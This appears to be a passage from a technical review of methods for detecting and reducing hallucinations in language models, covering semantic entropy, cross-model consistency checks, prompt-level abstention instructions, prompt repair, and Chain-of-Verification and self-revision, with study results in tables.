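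For longer text, the paper tested 150 factual claims from biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. For each claim, the software generated questions that the claim might answer, collected three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropy over the questions. Resampling the biography would not have worked, because a new passage might discuss the person's family where the old one discussed their career. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

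Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when a satellite television service launched, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Because a year does not entail a specific day, the software put these answers in separate groups and treated a right answer as doubtful.

### Errors that a model repeats

If ten samples all give the same wrong answer, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten identical right answers.

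Drawing more samples does not solve this. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time. Ten samples will all match in about 60% of cases, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A hundred samples would let the wrapper estimate the 95% more precisely, but a question the model answers correctly 95% of the time would get about the same score. The score depends only on how often the model gives an answer, regardless of whether it is true. In Huang's terms, agreement among samples from one model supplies no independent witness.

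Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover these errors. They designed it to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant change such as a new random seed can alter them. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant in one sample and the wrong one in the next. A misconception learned in training is a different kind of error. They argue that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in their tests of 2023 models, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect other errors too.

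A newer comparison is much less encouraging. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 scores on seven datasets with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, usually with ten samples per question. Five of the scores bring out the main differences:

- Semantic entropy uses the formula above, with groups based on the similarity of embeddings.
- Graded similarity (technically, von Neumann entropy) uses the degree of similarity between every pair of answers and does not sort them into groups.
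- TopK adds the average uncertainty over candidate tokens to the variance in average log probability across samples. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so only the variance remained.
- CoCoA multiplies the draft's negative log probability by its average dissimilarity to the samples.
- The trained combination is a classifier that uses both token and meaning features, and it needs labelled examples.

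The AUROCs for GPT-5.4 were:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
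| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

Semantic entropy was close to useless on four of the seven datasets. Among questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on the ambiguous questions to 99% on the financial summaries.

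Not all of these were truly repeated errors. Two cheque amounts that differ by one digit have very similar embeddings, so the software can put them in the same group. Graded similarity, which uses the same embeddings, scored far higher on both the cheques and the financial summaries, so the samples must have differed in a useful way that the grouping discarded. Some of the gap between these results and Farquhar and colleagues' 0.790 may come from the grouping method and the datasets, rather than from newer models repeating themselves more.

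Token probabilities helped detect some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. When all samples fell into one group, TopK was typically higher for hallucinations than for right answers on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of those hallucinations, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the median right answer. CoCoA is also weak here because its second factor is zero when every sample matches the draft.

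The comparison does not establish a best method. The trained combination came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 pairings of model and dataset, but Pawar and colleagues did not test it on a question type for which it had no labels. The datasets had only 30 to 200 questions each, and on every one the leading method's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 improved the trained combination on the multi-step questions but made it worse than chance on the ambiguous ones. A wrapper around GPT-6 Astra could not use the last three columns of the table, because they all use log probabilities.

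### Comparing answers across models

Another model may not repeat the first one's mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues measure this with three quantities, using similarities between the embeddings of answers:

- AU is 1 minus the average similarity among the target model's own answers.
- TU is 1 minus the average similarity between the target's answers and those of other models.
- EU is TU − AU, the extra disagreement that appears when other models answer.

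Suppose the target answers "Ortiz" every time, while half of the answers from other models name Lind. If matching names have a similarity of 1 and different names have a similarity of 0, AU is 0 and TU is 0.5. This gives the gate a warning that sampling the target alone could not have produced. The recommended total score, AU + EU, equals TU, so in practice the wrapper compares the target's answers with those of the other models.

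The test used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies on ten tasks. For a fair comparison, both measures used ten answers, with two from each of the five models for TU and all ten from the target for AU. TU had a higher average AUROC on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on multi-step questions. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the target was most consistent, EU was still clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier systems would miss these cases because they consulted a second model only when the first model's answers disagreed with each other.

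A gate gains less than the AUROCs suggest. When the gate let through 80% of the multi-step answers, TU raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy at the same coverage fell from 75% to 73%. On the open-ended version of SimpleQA, TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models.

The method works best when a question has one right answer that models phrase similarly. It did poorly on summaries, where good answers can look very different, so the second model creates false alarms.

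*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) applies the comparison to individual sentences. Its system, FINCH-ZK, sends reworded versions of the prompt to several models and splits the original response into sentences. A judge model then compares each sentence with each sample and assigns 0 if the sample supports it, 1 if the sample contradicts it and 0.5 if the sample does neither. The sentence's score is a weighted average of these values. If two samples support a sentence, six contradict it and two do neither, its score with equal weights is 0.7.

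One example is a short biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The system accepted ten of the eleven sentences and flagged the other, which said his doctorate was from Berkeley when it was from Brandeis. A single score for the whole response would not have shown which sentence was wrong.

The system was compared with an upgraded version of SelfCheckGPT on FELM, a set of 847 questions and responses with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contained an error, recall is the share of faulty responses that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

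| Method, judged on whole responses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 73.7% | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| FINCH-ZK with samples from one model | 77.2% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| FINCH-ZK | 83.8% | 53.2% | 65.1% |
| FINCH-ZK with Llama 4 Scout as judge | 72.5% | 80.5% | 76.3% |

Rewording the prompt seems to add little by itself, since F1 in the second row is the same as SelfCheckGPT's. Using several models raises F1 by about 3 points, mostly by reducing false alarms, but the standard system still misses nearly half of the faulty responses. Changing the judge made a far bigger difference than diversifying the samples, so a developer who wants a better consistency check should probably try a different judge before adding more sources of samples.

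### Whether a second model errs independently

A second model is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, but the evidence is that models' mistakes are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

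Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and a second model also gets 60 of those wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, one time in three, the models would agree on 20 errors, and a gate that compares their answers would miss those 20. If they matched 60% of the time, the gate would miss 36. It would still catch the other 64, including some that the first model would have repeated in every sample.

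Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, so choosing a different supplier helps somewhat. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and other common features. A developer who pairs the two strongest models therefore gets a less independent check. A weaker second model, however, will disagree with many right answers. Kim and colleagues saw both effects when they used one model's answers to grade another. The grader accepted errors that it shared and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

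More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's low accuracy to shared errors, but weaker models in the group could also have reduced it.

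*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of that correlation may come from the events themselves, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

Models can also make the same error because they share a source. Five models from five companies may all wrongly answer "Ortiz" if they all took the answer from the port authority's 2023 report.

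## Instructions to abstain and other prompt-level controls

Besides using a wrapper to judge answers by the scores in the previous section, a developer can add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to withhold doubtful answers. This needs no labelled examples and usually no extra model call, so developers often try it first. But the developer no longer sets the cut-off directly. It depends on how the model responds to the instruction, which can differ greatly between models.

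### Forms of instruction

The port question from earlier, with the 2023 report attached, could carry any of these:

| Form | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | "If you don't know who the director is, you may say so." | How unsure is unsure enough |
| Supplied text only | "Use only the attached report. If it doesn't answer the question, reply 'not in the report'." | Whether the report answers the question |
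| Stated threshold | "Name the director only if you are at least 90% sure. Otherwise reply 'unsure'." | How sure it is |
| Stated penalty | "A correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name loses 9, and 'unsure' scores 0." | How sure it is, and what threshold the points imply |
| Prompt repair | "whos teh port directer now" becomes "Who is the port director now?" | Whether to answer at all |

By the break-even rule, the threshold and the penalty in these examples should produce the same behaviour, but with the penalty the model has to calculate the threshold itself. The supplied-text instruction targets answers that are unfaithful to the text rather than false ones. A model that overlooks the word "now" can reply "Ortiz" and still plausibly appear to have followed the instruction.

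None of these sentences contains Lind's name. The first four can only change which questions the model answers and how carefully it reads. Prompt repair is a partial exception, because some repair tools also add facts.

### Raising the penalty for errors

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more cautious as the stated penalty grows. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a very hard expert test), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In the prompt, they described the scoring behind the break-even rule, with a penalty λ as high as 100, and asked for a best answer and a confidence level. They did not include the threshold that λ implies.

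The models kept answering almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence did not change either. The results were nearly identical with a second prompt that told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low.

To see whether the models were at least consistent with their own ratings, Wang and colleagues applied the break-even rule to each stated confidence and compared the result with what the model did. They also calculated the score each model would have earned if outside software had enforced the rule. These are some of the HLE results for penalties of 10 or more, with scores divided by 1 + λ:

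| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

GPT-5 nano is the clearest case. It answered at about 50% confidence, although the penalty called for at least 91%.

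Enforcing the rule from outside helped all ten models on HLE, but they all still scored below zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. (GPT-5 nano's 0.00 is a rounded −0.004.) The confidence ratings were also badly wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's average confidence of 91% was off by about 84 percentage points. The claim that models recognise their uncertainty but fail to act on it is therefore too generous for HLE, though it fits GPQA Diamond better. There, GPT-5 mini's confidence was within about 9 points of its accuracy on average, yet only 16% of its decisions matched the rule at high penalties.

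An outside rule can also lower a model's score. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence was too low on the easy GSM8K problems, so enforcing the rule withheld correct answers and reduced its average score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425.

### Paying for "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a more detailed prompt. They told the model it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for "I don't know", and they asked it to give a confidence between 0 and 1. They also put five norms in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question. The model should be truthful, treat topics with respect and humility, avoid assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for its words, and value reason and clarity.

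The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model said "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess. This made false abstention measurable, because a correct guess showed that the model had withheld a right answer.

With GPT-5 mini, the full prompt produced 56% coverage and a selective risk of 36%. Removing one part at a time showed what each part contributed:

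- Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76% and selective risk to 43%.
- Without the norms, coverage rose to 68% or 69% and selective risk to 42%.
- Without the request for a confidence rating, coverage collapsed to 25%. Selective risk fell to 26%, but the model withheld many more right answers.

The improvement came almost entirely from the model's choice of which answers to give, not from greater knowledge. Counting its forced guesses, the model was wrong on 55.0% of all questions with the norms and 55.5% without them. Used alone, the norm against unsupported assumptions had a selective risk of 36.5%, nearly as good as all five together.

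Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs, and the results show that the model was doing little arithmetic. The table gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining, followed by what GPT-5 mini did. The first row is the version without norms.

| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
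| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold changed almost nothing. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given, whereas a model maximising its points would have given none. In the ordinary range, the size of the reward hardly mattered either. Without the norms, coverage was 69% with a reward of 0.2 and 65% with a reward of 0.8, although the break-even confidence rises from 60% to 90%. Offering some reward for abstaining seems to matter more than its size.

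How much the I-CALM prompt improves on a simple gate depends on the model. Zong and colleagues compared it with asking for confidence, without payoffs or norms, and releasing only the most confident answers at the same coverage. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. I-CALM scored 29% higher on average across three models. It scored 78% higher with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and 16% higher with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but 8% lower with GPT-5 mini.

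The prompt was also much less useful when the model could answer few questions correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions, GPT-5 mini got 87.3% wrong with a plain prompt. With I-CALM, it declined to answer about a quarter of the questions and got 87.1% of the rest wrong. The model's identity is in some doubt, since an appendix lists "GPT-5 mini" under the API name "gpt-5.5" without explanation.

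### Stating the threshold

Kumaran and colleagues gave models an explicit confidence threshold for answering. To their multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, they added a fifth option to ask an all-knowing model for help. They prompted the model to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100 without printing the number, then answer if the rating was above T% and choose the fifth option if it was below. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

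GPT-4o abstained more often as the instructed threshold T rose, and the answers it did give became more accurate. To test whether this reflected real uncertainty, Kumaran and colleagues took its token probabilities from an earlier run in which it could not abstain. Those probabilities predicted its later abstentions about as strongly as the threshold did, and far better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

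GPT-4o did not apply the threshold literally, though, so a developer who writes "90%" into a prompt shouldn't expect a 90% cut-off. According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o with 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or abstain when T was about 46%, which is much more cautious than the instruction required. The curve also implies that if T were above roughly 82%, the model would abstain more often than not even at full confidence.

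The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. Kumaran and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The main experiment used one that led Gemma to abstain on 100% of questions at that threshold. It differs from the original only in small wording changes, such as replacing "if you are more than T % confident" with "should your confidence be above" the threshold.

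This selection shows how Gemma performs with a good prompt, not a typical one. No model can be more than 100% confident, so a model told to answer only above that threshold should always abstain, yet seven of the 20 paraphrases produced abstention rates of 80% or less. The study also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when invited in general terms to abstain, which makes the remaining models look more responsive as a group.

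In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then shifted the activations along it. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme, which is good evidence that internal confidence influences the decision to abstain. But the accuracy of the answers Gemma gave fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so a model can act on its confidence and still be poor at identifying its errors.

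### Why the studies seem to disagree

The first study suggests that models ignore instructions about risk, while the next two suggest that they can follow them. Their designs differ in several ways:

| Study | Number in the prompt | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Penalty for a wrong answer | Exam questions and mathematics, in the model's own words | Ten, some with extended reasoning |
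| Zong and colleagues | Payoffs, including one for abstaining | Short factual answers | Mostly small, inexpensive models |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Confidence threshold | Four-option factual questions, with no written reasoning | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B |

The penalty was the only thing that the first two studies both tested, and both saw little change when they raised it. Wang and colleagues raised it to 100, and Zong and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100. Both used a model they call GPT-5 mini, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain why one study reports a failure and the other a success. I-CALM's gains came from the reward for abstaining, the norms and the request for confidence, none of which Wang and colleagues varied in the same way.

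The threshold results are harder to reconcile with the other findings, because there the number did matter. One plausible reason is that a threshold can be compared directly with a confidence rating, whereas a penalty first has to be converted into a threshold. Another is that the studies treated abstaining differently. In the threshold study, it was a numbered option that brought help from an expert, and in I-CALM it earned points. In the first study it earned nothing, and the prompt had just asked for the model's best answer, which may have encouraged it to answer.

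The task may also matter. A model choosing between five numbers can abstain as easily as it can answer, but a model that has written out a solution to a mathematics problem has to discard that work to abstain. None of the three studies tested a threshold and its equivalent penalty on the same model with the same questions, so they can't separate the effect of wording from that of the task.

The two studies also tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a model is more likely to abstain when it is less confident. Wang and colleagues tested whether it adjusts its confidence cut-off for abstaining when the stakes change. A model could easily abstain more when it is less confident but use the same cut-off whatever the stakes.

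The safest approach for a developer who knows the penalty for a wrong answer is to convert it into a confidence threshold before writing the prompt, then test the model on labelled questions to see what cut-off it actually applies.

### Right answers lost

PopQA's two-step test recovers the withheld guesses, so its results show how many correct answers each prompt withheld. The table converts the reported rates for GPT-5 mini into counts per 1,000 questions. "Confidence cut-off" is the simple gate that releases the most confident answers.

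| Method | Right, given | Wrong, given | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 453 | 517 | 3 | 27 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 226 | 64 | 257 | 453 |
| Confidence cut-off | 382 | 182 | 83 | 353 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 86 | 350 |

Plain permission to abstain prevented most of the wrong answers, but it also suppressed more than half of the right ones. The same sentence had a much milder effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which still answered 70% of the questions. It was useless on Llama 3 8B, which answered only 0.2%.

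Zong and colleagues regard the low coverage as impractical for GPT-5 mini too, but whether it is depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 1, permission and I-CALM score almost the same (162 and 164 points per 1,000 questions), and the confidence cut-off scores 200. With a penalty of 3, permission is the only method in the table with a positive score. With a penalty of 9, all four score below zero, so the developer should not let this model answer these questions unaided.

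GPT-4o's results look worse with a general invitation to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues told it that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Right answers fell from 63.7% of questions to 30.0%, and wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left about 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong, so the instruction did only slightly better than chance. Given the same option, the other three models abstained on 27% to 82% of questions.

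GPT-4o had a useful signal despite the poor result, since its token probabilities ranked these answers well, as the previous section showed. A gate based on those probabilities would probably have kept many more right answers at the same coverage. The false warning about missing options may also have contributed to the loss by leading the model to decline questions it could answer.

### False details in the prompt

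Sometimes the user's own text contains an error. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) tested how models respond to such errors using 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease that does not exist. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model accepted the invented detail as real or elaborated on it.

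Across six models, this happened in 66% of cases on average with the default prompt. An instruction to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly improve the results.

The instruction therefore changed behaviour substantially, but the remaining rate was still too high for clinical use. It also conflicts with the supplied-text rule described earlier, because it requires the model to compare the patient's notes with what it learned in training. A model that treats the notes as its only source has no basis for questioning a disease it finds there.

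These rates don't measure how often the same instruction would make a model doubt a real but unusual finding. Where false details are rare, the instruction could easily cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 notes contain a false detail. Reducing the hallucination rate on those notes from 66% to 44% would prevent 22 hallucinations. If the instruction also makes the model wrongly question a real detail in 1% of the other notes, it would create 99 false alarms.

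### Repairing the user's prompt

A wrapper can also rewrite an unclear question before the model sees it. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, built a tool of this kind for small models that run on phones and similar devices. It works in four steps:

1. Simple rules score the prompt for typing errors, completeness, fluency and clarity. If the prompt is good enough, the tool leaves it alone.
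2. Otherwise, the tool sends it to one or more specialists. A cleaner corrects spelling and grammar, a paraphraser improves the wording, and a fact-adder writes up to three short background facts.
3. Checks reject any edit that moves too far from the original, drops a name or number, or makes the prompt too long.
4. The tool combines the accepted edits and passes the result to the model. If it accepts none, it passes on the original.

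The model that answers stays fixed, but the specialists are fine-tuned versions of the same kind of model. The fact-adder was trained on Wikipedia and Wikidata, so it can add information to the prompt that neither the user nor the original model supplied. This information can be out of date. For example, a fact-adder trained on 2023 data about the port authority might add that Ortiz is the director.

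Shim and colleagues tested the tool on Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 examples from each of six benchmarks. Three measured accuracy on reasoning, mathematics and common-sense questions. For the other three, GPT-5 judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. The averages were:

| Model | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, repaired | Free of hallucination, original prompt | Free of hallucination, repaired |
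|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.7% | 66.0% | 44.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 71.5% | 51.9% | 53.3% |

These gains are small. On the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, the smaller model improved by 2 percentage points, or ten answers out of 500, which could be chance. The largest gain, on FActScore, was 27 answers, but 78% of the repaired answers there still contained a hallucination.

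Repair helped accuracy more when the prompts were damaged. After random deletion of 15% of the words, the smaller model's accuracy dropped to 40.2%, and the tool raised it to 47.6%, recovering about a third of the loss. Shim and colleagues report only accuracy for damaged prompts, so these results do not establish that correcting typing errors reduces hallucination.

Removing one specialist at a time separates the two benefits. With 10% of words deleted from the prompts, removing the cleaner cut the smaller model's gain from 7.0 points to 0.6. On clean prompts, removing the fact-adder cut its gain from 2.3 points to 0.5. Most of the gain on clean prompts therefore depended on the added facts and should not count as evidence that better wording alone makes a model more accurate.

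Longer prompts are not necessarily better for small models. Shim and colleagues also tried three methods that search for a better general instruction by writing and scoring many candidates. All three lowered both accuracy and factuality. The worst, PromptWizard, added about 3,500 tokens, compared with an average of 48 for the repair tool, and cut the smaller model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 42.2% to 10.4%. Developers designed these methods for large models, and here the small model had to write the instructions as well as follow them, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with a stronger model.

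## Verification prompts and the repair of drafts

After the model writes a draft, a wrapper can try to repair it by sending the model verification prompts or by comparing the draft with documents. A repair can correct a wrong answer, which a gate cannot do, but it can also make a right answer wrong.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced a procedure in which one model does all the work:

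1. It drafts an answer as usual.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It reads the draft alongside the new answers and writes a revised version.

In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates a question about where each person was born, and its answers are Chicago, Queens and Boston. Queens is part of New York City, so the model keeps Trump in the revised list and removes the other two.

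The procedure relied on birthplaces the model could already state but had not used when writing the list, so it added no new information. With Llama 65B, an open-weight model from 2023, about 17% of the names in such lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. These figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure how much the model knew but failed to use.

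### Hiding the draft

In the simplest version, called joint, the model writes the questions and their answers in one response, with the draft still in the prompt. Language models tend to repeat what is in their prompt, so an answer about Clinton's birthplace may copy the mistake in the list above it. The two-step version moves the questions to a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence each other either.

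A verification question can also repeat the draft's claim, as in "Was Clinton born in New York?" instead of "Where was Clinton born?" Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

These are the main results for Llama 65B:

| Test | Measure | Draft | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | Precision | 17% | 29% | 32% |
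| Wikipedia category lists | Precision | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with several short answers | F1 | 39% | 46% | 48% |
| Biographies | Facts supported | 55.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft helped on all four tests. For biographies, adding another prompt to compare each new answer with the draft raised the figure further, to 71.4%.

Much of the gain came from deletion. On the birthplace questions, the two-step version did best, with a precision of 36%. It cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but right names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call a relatively small reduction. In the biographies, the best version cut the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying by the supported shares shows that supported facts fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8, and unsupported facts from 7.3 to 3.5. On the questions with several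 short answers, however, the share of correct answers that the model found also rose, from 38% to 46%, so revision must have added right answers that the draft lacked.

### A checker with the writer's knowledge

Hiding the draft prevents copying, but both answers come from the same weights. If a model learned from old data that Ortiz runs the port, it will probably give the same name again, as with repeated samples, and the check will confirm the error. Huang makes the general objection that the value of a second pass depends on what information it adds to the first. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same objection for engineering, where a model often lacks detailed, current facts. Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that the model's own abilities limit the improvement, and suggest adding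 a search to the third step.

The best-known evidence for the objection concerns reasoning rather than facts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (a different Huang from the reviewer), asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. They compared this with earlier experiments that used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. These are the accuracies on school mathematics (GSM8K) and common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA):

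| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, revision cannot lower accuracy, because the model is never asked to change a right answer. The key also lets random guessing raise accuracy. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two new guesses at each missed question would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors and raise its accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

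When asked to review its answers without the answer key, GPT-3.5 lost nearly half of its accuracy on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request pushed the model towards other plausible options. The declines for GPT-4 are less certain because they come from only 200 questions per test.

Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful. Earlier work had reported that revision raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44 to 67. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision, and revising that draft lowered the score to 75.1. A fair test of whether the review adds anything therefore starts by moving any instructions from the review prompt into the original prompt.

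### Repair rate and harm rate

The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right. The harm rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, r the repair rate and h the harm rate, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Revision therefore raises accuracy only when a is below r / (r + h).

Two hypothetical checkers illustrate what the net figure can leave out. Each revises 1,000 answers from a model that gets 700 right, then 1,000 from a model that gets 900 right.

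| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | 20% | 50% |
| Harm rate | 1.4% | 14.3% |
| 700 right at first: repaired / harmed | 60 / 10 | 150 / 100 |
| Net change | +50 | +50 |
| 900 right at first: repaired / harmed | 20 / 13 | 50 / 129 |
| Net change | +7 | −79 |

With the weaker model, both checkers leave 250 errors, so their accuracy is equal, but B has made 100 correct answers wrong, possibly including easy ones that users relied on. If the developer then upgrades the model and the rates stay the same, A still helps slightly, but B does serious damage.

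Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used these rates to study 29 open-weight models. When one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, revised its answers to yes/no questions about a passage (the BoolQ benchmark), it repaired 122 wrong answers and harmed 159 right ones, for a repair rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4%. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if the first answers are less than about 86.5% accurate, and this model's were 89.3% accurate.

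A net change near zero can also mean either that checking changed no answers or that repairs and harmful changes nearly cancelled out. On GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after checking, because the procedure kept every original answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, with 27 repairs and 31 harmful changes.

### Later models

The results for newer models are more mixed than those of 2023. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of Zhang's 28 BoolQ tests, 10 of 28 GSM8K tests and 9 of 26 tests of causal inference. Models trained to reason at length before answering also had mixed results. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3 points on causal inference, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on GSM8K. A larger and a smaller related model, both built on Llama, lost 0.2 and 1.8 points on BoolQ. The claim that revision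 always lowers accuracy therefore no longer holds, but a developer can't assume it will raise accuracy.

The wording of the review prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different review prompts for the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Prompts that pushed the model to switch answers added more harmful changes than useful ones.

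Some of the reported gains may have little to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes how scoring software records a repair when it cannot find an answer in the first response but can find one in the second. Changing the prompts to fix such failures reversed the apparent effect of revision on the same models and tasks. Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K is suspect for this reason. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured 81.6% for the same model's first answers on a sample of GSM8K. Most of its "wrong" answers in Zhang's test were probably cut short or badly formatted.

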